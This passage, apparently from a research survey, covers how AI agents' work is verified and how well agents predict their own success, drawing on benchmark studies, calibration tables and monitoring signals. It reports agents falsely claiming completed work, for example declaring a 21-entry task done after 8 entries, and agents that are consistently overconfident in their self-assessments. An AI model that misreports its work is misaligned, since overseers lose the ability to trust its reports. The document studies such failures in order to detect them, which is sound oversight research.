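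Logs can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. *Hearsay* (2026) found that 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs of SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of these calls, so the logs omitted failed attempts. An agent that truthfully reported such an attempt would appear to have made it up.

Even a complete log may not show what happened to the work. In one *AgentSWE* case, an agent reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, and the log marked the operation as completed, but the workspace did not contain the file from that change.

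### Inspecting the result

Inspecting the workspace itself would have exposed that error. *StructAgent* (2026) builds this check into the agent's loop. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It declared the work done after 8, but a separate checker read the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access helps by testing the same judges with and without tools. For tasks that changed files, databases or documents, the judges with tools also got a copy of the final environment. Access raised the F1 score from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both then beat most of the stronger models that judged without access, but they still made many errors.

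Fixed rules for inspecting the result can be too rigid. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the official rules of several web benchmarks with expert judgements and found that the rules recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park". In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks, including tau2-bench. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%), although some of those verdicts came from LLM judges rather than fixed rules. *J-tau* (2026) reports that tau-bench still contains impossible tasks after revisions. Some of Advani's 616 false successes may therefore be good work that the benchmark wrongly marked as failed.

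### Reviewers that investigate

A more flexible option is a separate agent that decides what to inspect. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks the work of agents operating phones and computers. The checker first explores the application, then writes a list of requirements and checks each one using screenshots, files or databases. It never accepts the other agent's completion message as proof. The researchers compared it with a model that judged screenshots in a single pass and with an automatically written script that queried the application's data. All three used Gemini 3 Flash.

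| Checker | | Phone apps | Desktop apps | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge | Failed runs accepted | 15% | 28% | 25% |
| | Successful runs rejected | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Generated script | Failed runs accepted | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| | Successful runs rejected | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| VeriCUA | Failed runs accepted | 8% | 14% | 5% |
| | Successful runs rejected | 12% | 29% | 40% |

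VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports. It gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, and the table counts these as rejections. The scripts did worse partly because they were written without first exploring the application and sometimes looked for data in the wrong place.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off on web tasks. Its reviewer writes the criteria before it sees the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. In two sets of human-labelled runs, the reviewer accepted only 1% and 8% of failures but rejected about a third of successes.

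A stronger model alone did not remove the trade-off between accepting failures and rejecting successes. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older judge, it accepted 10% of the failures in the first set, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of the successes, up from 24%. Human annotators also missed failures. After reading the new reviewer's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

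## Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

AI agents can predict to some extent whether they will succeed, but they nearly always overestimate their chances. On hard coding problems, their estimates often separate successful runs from failed ones little better than chance, while in web research an agent's confidence in its final answer is quite informative. Stronger models tend to overestimate their chances by less. Much of that is because they succeed more often, and it is unclear whether they are any better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

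### Before, during and after a coding run

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates of success from different stages of the same runs. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. A separate agent built on the same model made the estimates. Before the run, it saw the task and the code but could not execute anything, which kept it from starting on the problem. During the run, it saw the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it inspected the code with the finished patch applied.

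The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
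| After the run | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the run, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the run, the agents' average estimates of their chance of success were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher.

The estimates also ranked the runs poorly. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates had an AUROC of 0.64 before the run (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it (0.42 to 0.67). The intervals are wide because 100 tasks produced only 22 to 35 successes per model.

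All three models ranked runs slightly better before the work began than after seeing the patch, even though they had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to support a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. The advance estimate was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath. The estimate after reviewing the finished patch was 82%, because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

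A bias towards their own work doesn't explain the models' high estimates. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models gave GPT's patches the higher estimates, and those patches did succeed more often in the main experiment, but both were overconfident about either model's work.

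During the run, average confidence fell for every model. The drop was little help in predicting failure, because the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs (by 46 points, against 38). Its average estimate was 17% three quarters of the way through, below its real success rate, and 61% once the patch was finished. Because the runs were the same, a swing this large in the average can't reflect real information about the work. It may partly reflect the prompts, since the mid-run prompt asked about signs of confusion and the later one asked whether the patch was correct.

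### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to find problems with the patch before estimating its chance of success. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for all three models. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

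Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes led it to a real fault. In one task, the agent had to make the library catalogue Open Library return an additional book identifier. An ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance.

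However, lower estimates automatically improve calibration when most runs fail, so the better scores don't show that the prompt added information. If it did, confidence should fall more for failing patches than for passing ones. GPT's confidence fell almost equally, by 12 points for failing patches and 11 for passing ones. Statistically rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates improved its calibration far more and needed no second review. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for passing ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The prompt may have added information for these two models, but with so few successes the differences could be due to chance.

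Asking several models did not solve the problem. With the ordinary advance prompt, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

Newer coding systems use similar prompts. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes one that makes an agent audit its own patch up to three times, starting from the assumption that the patch is wrong. The agent must work out the correct result from the original request before looking at what the patch produces. Otherwise it may take the expected answer from the code's output, and even a wrong patch will pass that test.

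Such prompts also help newer models, but only partly. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to look for problems beyond the stated requirements. Its measure of foresight rose by 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 for Opus 5, but each model's task completion rate fell by about 2 points. In one case, Opus 5 anticipated a later fix but also made cleanup changes that broke the original task. Models could usually repair a defect once someone described it, so their main difficulty was finding it.

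Agents can estimate their success more accurately when asked a narrower question. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models gave unreliable estimates for whole patches, but their Brier scores improved sharply when they rated only the requirement that a reviewer had challenged. A single missed requirement makes a patch fail, so an agent can be rightly confident about each requirement and still overestimate the chance that the whole patch will succeed. For example, if a patch has ten independent requirements and each has a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is only about 60%.

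### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) began with simpler work, asking Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short Python tasks before writing any code. They switched off the models' reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the whole problem in its hidden thinking before giving its estimate. Although the prompt warned that failure would have serious consequences, every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

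The researchers then gave each model nine job offers in a row so that it could learn from experience. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. They showed the model its earlier decisions and their results, and told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

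GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many offers it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth one, and its profit rose even though its ranking of the tasks did not improve. It could already tell promising tasks from unpromising ones to some extent, but it profited from this only once it became more selective. For instance, an agent that accepts half of its offers and succeeds on 70% of those earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per offer.

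The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight offers, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

The models mostly acted in line with their estimates of success. Each was somewhat risk-averse and accepted offers when its confidence was above a fairly consistent level. Their poor decisions therefore came mainly from estimates that were too high, which suggests that more accurate estimates would improve their decisions.

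Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that they had all failed. This made the comparison fair, but it also let a model do well by recognising tasks that are hard for language models in general. The profits are therefore weak evidence that a model knows its own strengths.

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that succeeded, which at first improved the ranking. But it also rose slowly in runs that failed, and the ranking then got worse. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked their runs significantly better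 at the end than after the first step.

The rising confidence contrasts with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured. In their study, an agent looked for warning signs in another agent's run, while here the agent assessed its own work as it went. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

Neither study compared the models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right. Repeating that experiment with long coding tasks would be expensive.

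### More informative estimates in web research

An agent's confidence can be much more useful outside coding. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on two sets of questions that require long web searches and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the AUROC of their last-step confidence averaged 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, it was no higher than 0.60, partly because agents often abandoned one line of search for another.

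The final estimates are probably better partly because a research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question. If it is looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador, it can confirm each detail before it answers. A coding agent has to pass hidden tests, which may check cases it never considered. The academic exam results fit this explanation, since those answers are often harder to confirm by searching and the final AUROC was 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.79 to 0.92 on the English web-search questions.

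### Do stronger models judge themselves better?

The clearest evidence on whether agents can predict their success comes from *Blind Spots*, an October 2026 study of command-line tasks. Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was overconfident by 13 points. Two models with 9 billion parameters each, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident by 22 and 38 points respectively.

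Most of this difference comes from the success rates. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of attempts, Tmax-9B on 55% and Qwen3.5-9B on 42%. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate gives average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%, which differ by at most 9 points, compared with 31 for the success rates. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. On this benchmark, the training reduced overconfidence by 16 points, 13 from more successes and only 3 from lower estimates. On the harder benchmark, the estimates fell by about 7 points.

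Models with similar confidence can have very different abilities. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 then solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier benchmark, at 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. But it would have scored slightly better, at 0.20, if it had given its actual success rate as the estimate for every task.

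Stronger evidence comes from a test in which each model had to pick the most promising of 32 finished attempts at a task, all made by Qwen3.5-9B. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 achieved 53% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while the small models achieved 28% and 31%. A higher success rate can't explain GLM-5.2's advantage, because all the models judged the same attempts. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one was. The test measures how well models recognise good work, so it is only weak evidence about whether GLM-5.2 can foresee its own failures.

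Comparisons across model sizes are mixed:

- In the short Python tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, and their ranking appeared to improve. Barkan and colleagues found no such trend for GPT or Llama.
- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that a small model overestimated its scores more than a medium and a large one, which behaved alike.
- *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that larger models' confidence came closer to their actual performance on standard tasks, but remained far off on hard ones.
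- Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models whether to solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger system. Without special training, Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all did about equally badly.
- Among the web-research agents, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked its final answers better than the largest, Kimi K2.6, on all three benchmarks.

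More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. Reasoning models did no better than other models in the experiment with longer coding tasks, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on overestimation. Giving agents more information about the task did reduce overestimation.

### Tests of newer models

Models released in 2026 are still mostly overconfident. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from compiled versions and documentation, then guess their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes guessing in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%.

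Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and usually guessed more than 10 points too low. But its first attempts scored 96.8%, so it had little room to guess too high. Both models did very badly on one program, scoring 7% and 14.5%, but each guessed about 70%, so Opus 5 did not guess low there as it had on easy programs.

*OWE-Bench* (November 2026) tested long engineering tasks in which agents could practise on some cases while others stayed hidden. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast its score on the hidden cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The prompt had pointed out the difference between practice and hidden cases, and the models expected a drop in score, but too small a one. Where the hidden cases were deliberately different from the practice cases, the forecasts allowed for only 27% of the actual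 drop.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another November study, tested eight models on 100 simulated household tasks. Each model controlled a virtual body, listed which of the task's requirements it would meet, and stated its confidence that the list was exactly right. It made a similar judgement after the run. The confidence figures therefore measure confidence in the forecast, which differs slightly from confidence in success.

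| Model | ECE before the run | ECE after | AUROC before the run | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
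| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

All eight models were generally overconfident, but their confidence distinguished successes from failures much better than in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues. The range of tasks probably helped. Some required only a wave or a nod, while others combined several chores, which made likely failures easier to spot.

A model's position in its company's lineup was a poor predictor of how well it judged its own success. GPT-6.1 Terra had lower calibration errors than the nominally more capable GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had lower errors than Claude Sonnet 5.5. Terra and Haiku also completed more of the tasks than Sol and Sonnet, so calibration may depend more on skill at the particular task than on general capability. However, Terra's predictions before the run had one of the lowest AUROC scores, which measure how well predictions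 rank successes above failures. GPT-6 Luna had the highest.

### Do models have special knowledge of themselves?

Training can make a model more capable without improving its self-assessment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback made the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in this training give higher scores to confident responses.

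Models probably also have little private insight into their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave on a range of tests, which mostly measured tendencies rather than success at tasks. When the models were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. If this also holds for task success, an operator may get as good a forecast by giving the agent's track record to another model as by asking the agent.

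## Which signals predict the outcome of a whole run?

No known signal reliably predicts the outcome of a run across models and tasks. The probabilities a model assigns to the words it generates, the agent's stated confidence and its consistency over repeated attempts are each useful in some settings and misleading in others. In some tests, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than the agent's own estimate. Classifiers that combine many signals predict better than single signals, but they have to be trained on past runs with known outcomes, and the probabilities they produce can be wrong for a new task or agent.

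### How each signal is computed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cheapest signal is the probability of the action that the model wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compute it in two ways for an action of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

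length-normalized probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a sequence probability of 0.72 and a length-normalized probability of 0.85. Normalizing stops a long action from looking doubtful just because it is long. Researchers often use the logarithms of these probabilities, which turn products into sums.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

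H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one candidate token has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. Bouchard and Chauhan compute it from the five most likely candidates for each token, then average it over all the tokens in the action.

Token probabilities mostly measure how predictable the wording is. A model can assign high probability to the wording of a refund request even when the customer doesn't qualify for a refund. It can also split probability between two equally good actions, which looks like doubt but isn't a sign of failure. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

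To measure verbalized confidence, Bouchard and Chauhan show the model the transcript up to its final action and ask whether the run succeeded and how likely that answer is to be correct. If the model answers "no" with 80% confidence, its estimate of success is 20%. A variant uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked to judge the run. With both methods, an error the model hasn't detected can't lower the estimate.

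Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires running the whole task again, usually several times, and comparing the attempts. One measure divides the number of tools that both attempts used by the number that either used. If the original run looked up a booking, cancelled it and issued a refund, and a repeat did the same without cancelling, the agreement is 2/3. Other measures compare the order of the actions or the closing messages, or ask an LLM judge whether two attempts reached the same outcome. None of these measures can detect an error that the agent makes every time. Repeating a run may also be impossible outside a test, since the first attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

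A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If h is the list of activations at a chosen point, such as the last token of the final message, a simple probe estimates the chance of success as

σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are weights learned from runs with known outcomes and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probes cost almost nothing to run because the model has already computed h. They do need access to the model's internals and a new set of weights for each model. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that probes can separate questions nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could, which output probabilities alone do not reveal. But in the literature they surveyed, researchers had rarely used probes to judge whether an agent's actions were correct. One exception is *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which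 uses a cascade of probes to abort failing runs.

The trajectory itself also contains clues. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, compute several hundred features after every step. They include:

- counts of edits, searches and test runs
- the number of steps since the last edit, test or error
- which types of error have appeared and whether the number of failing tests is shrinking
- repeated actions, long stretches of reading without editing, and submitting without testing
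- the words used in the task, the agent's actions and the tools' replies

On SWE-bench Verified, the features also include measures of how closely the agent's work overlaps with the human fix, which an operator would not have for a new task. One set of decision trees estimates the chance of success, and another estimates the chance of failure. Removing every feature of the agent's behaviour cut the share of runs whose outcome the system could predict early from 35% to 23%. Removing any one group of these features made almost no difference, so the groups largely duplicate one another.

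Such features say little about whether the agent understood the task. An agent that edits the code, runs the tests and sees them pass leaves much the same record whether or not the tests cover the right behaviour. This may be partly why failure was easier to recognise than success on two of the three benchmarks. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, with a required confidence of 95%, the failure classifier called 8% of runs and was right about 93% of them. The success classifier called 0.2%. (These figures are for models absent from the training data.)

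### The signals compared on the same runs

In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan tested three signals (token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement) on four sets of tasks. Three sets came from tau2-bench, and the fourth contained multi-turn tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The agents used five fairly small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. To measure agreement, each agent repeated every task three times.

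The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each signal, averaged over the combinations of model and task set:

| Signal | Extra work per run | Average AUROC of best version |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement of actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement of closing messages | Three more runs and six text comparisons | 0.603 |
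| Agreement of outcomes, by LLM judge | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

The researchers picked the best version of each signal in each setting after seeing the results, which inflates the averages of signals with many versions. Token probabilities had at least a dozen versions and still did badly. The LLM judge had only one, so its 0.686 understates how well it did compared with signals that had more. Self-assessment came close to the agreement measures with a fraction of the computation, so it is the sensible default unless the repeated runs are needed for something else.

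The results behind these averages vary widely. Scoring a whole run requires combining token probabilities across turns, for instance by taking the mean or the lowest value. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest length-normalized probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where less confident runs were more likely to succeed. The AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of 240 combinations of measure, model and task set. Many of these results are imprecise, since the airline set has only 50 tasks and GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 12 telecom tasks, but in 21 of the 240 combinations the entire confidence interval was below 0.5.

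Agreement and self-assessment also failed in some settings. The LLM judge's agreement score reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but only 0.34 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and agreement between failed runs is not evidence that a run succeeded. Self-assessment using the word "True" scored 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models on the function-calling tasks, but 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

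Repeating the whole run also seems to matter for prediction. In a smaller test on airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the transcript fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.59. An agent may choose the same next action every time and still get different results from whole runs.

### Why confidence in steps doesn't multiply

Even when every step of a run must succeed, multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence for the run, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues show this with an example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so 50% is a perfectly calibrated confidence for either one. The product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the confidence in each step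 is still 50% and the product is still 25%, but the run can never succeed.

The missing information is the correlation between the steps, ρ. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When both probabilities are 1/2, the second term is ρ/4, so the total is 1/2 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1. p₁p₂ equals the total only when ρ = 0.

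For a run of T steps, the exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 did) × … × P(step T succeeds | all earlier steps did)

In the coin example, this correctly gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 or 1/2 × 0 = 0. Small risks add up over a long run, as they do over the many requirements of a patch. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier steps succeeded, a run of 50 steps has a 61% chance of success.

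The exact formula is hard to use because the agent often can't tell whether all its earlier steps succeeded. The later terms are also hard to estimate from past runs, since few long runs reach the later steps without an error.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of correlation in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects. A planning program supplied the shortest remaining route to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't make that route longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates for the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the measured chance of completing all 20 without an error was 0.62, because successes tended to occur together.

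Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can still overestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds, because the confidences themselves are too high. In another test, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. Errors were measurably correlated in only one condition, where correlation had about a tenth as much effect as overconfidence in the single answers.

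Multiplying step confidences also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents can retry. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about a third of the way through, with an average stated confidence of 86% in the faulty action. In 60% of these runs, it later got back to where it had been, as measured by the remaining route. Only 10% succeeded, largely because the detour had used up too much of the 50-step limit, and confidence in a single step does not account for those lost steps.

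*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to combine step confidences without multiplying them. If an agent states confidences of 95%, 60% and 90% over three steps, the last value is 90%, the mean is 82% and the minimum is 60%. Using the last value means assuming that only the final decision matters, and using the minimum means assuming that a run is as reliable as its weakest step.

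For a standard agent in ALFWorld, the calibration error was 0.31 with the last confidence value, 0.29 with the mean and 0.26 with the minimum. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, all three were between 0.33 and 0.34. The minimum can never be higher than the other two, so it automatically looks better when agents are overconfident, and these results don't show that the step with the lowest confidence is especially informative. The minimum also tends to fall as a run gets longer, because there are more chances for a low value.

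The same paper uses stated confidence to change how the agent works. The agent keeps its past confidences and the reasons for them in its context, and when its confidence in an action falls below a threshold, it reconsiders by sampling three alternatives. With this system, the calibration error of the minimum confidence fell from 0.26 to 0.09 on ALFWorld and from 0.33 to 0.21 on WebShop. Some of the improvement may come from the agent succeeding more often.

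### Can stated confidence beat a step counter?

A monitor needs estimates during the run, and they should be calibrated at each point where it might act. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for each step, counting only the runs that reach it. They also define a pooled version, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, which pairs every estimate with the final outcome of its run and computes the ordinary expected calibration error over the pairs from all steps.

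Pooling estimates from different checkpoints can hide serious errors. Suppose an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success. One hundred runs reach an early checkpoint and 70 of them eventually succeed, so the agent is underconfident by 10 points. Fifty of those runs are still going at a later checkpoint and 20 of them succeed, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Of the 150 pooled estimates, 90 come from successful runs. That is exactly 60%, so the pooled error is zero even though the agent is wrong at both checkpoints.

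Something similar happened when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. Its pooled error was 0.125, but the model was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth and last. A statistical correction fitted to the pooled estimates cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

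Lin and colleagues found overconfidence late in the run in all four combinations of model and task they tested this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the models, was overconfident at every step of the HotpotQA runs, by 25 points early on and 61 points late, though the late figure is based on only 13 estimates. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B went from 12 points of underconfidence over the first ten steps to 42 points of overconfidence over the last ten.

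This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early. In the HotpotQA test with Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the sixth. An agent whose confidence stays the same will therefore become overconfident as the easy runs finish.

The step number is therefore a useful baseline. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that estimates the chance of success from the step number alone. The table compares it with the agent's stated chance of success and with the product of its step confidences. It gives the AUROC over all checkpoints, with the pooled calibration error in brackets:

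| | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 (0.125) | 0.63 (0.084) | 0.56 (0.046) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 (0.209) | 0.73 (0.193) | 0.76 (0.021) |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 (0.650) | 0.66 (0.093) | 0.77 (0.009) |

In ALFWorld, the step number predicted a run's outcome clearly better than the agent's stated confidence. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number and was less well calibrated, but neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence ranked runs significantly better, because the runs were so short that the step number had an AUROC of only 0.50. Stated confidence was still much worse calibrated.

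Llama's score of 0.29 means that its stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Its estimates rose as runs went on, but longer runs were more likely to fail. The statistical correction reduced its calibration error to almost zero, but only by replacing nearly every estimate with 11%.

These comparisons understate how useful stated confidence could be in the common case where an operator is comparing runs at the same step. The step number gets its AUROC by separating early checkpoints from late ones. It gives the same estimate for ten runs that have all reached step 20, so it can't help the operator choose which to stop. Stated confidence might help, even if its AUROC is lower when all checkpoints are pooled.

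The total length of a run appears to be an even better signal, but a monitor can't use it until the run ends. Adding total length to the HotpotQA baseline raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. A study that includes it by mistake will therefore make a predictor look more useful than it could be in a live run.

### Reading the whole record

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from January 2026, combines token probabilities from an entire finished run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduce each run to 48 features in four groups:

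- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its values at the first and last steps
- the number and length of the steps

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. One version keeps all 48 features. The other penalizes weights so that many become zero, which leaves fewer features. The researchers chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 runs of a question-answering task, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks and other more flexible methods.

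They tested it on eight benchmarks with agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and it generally beat stated confidence and simple averages of token probabilities. Most of the benchmarks consist of questions that the agent answers with the help of tools, so they are less like long working tasks than SWE-bench is. An LLM judge that agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time decided which runs had succeeded. The table shows the results of the shorter version on seven of the benchmarks, each time after training on the same benchmark:

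| Benchmark | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 0.082 | 0.183 | 0.73 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions needing several steps) | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.67 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.82 |
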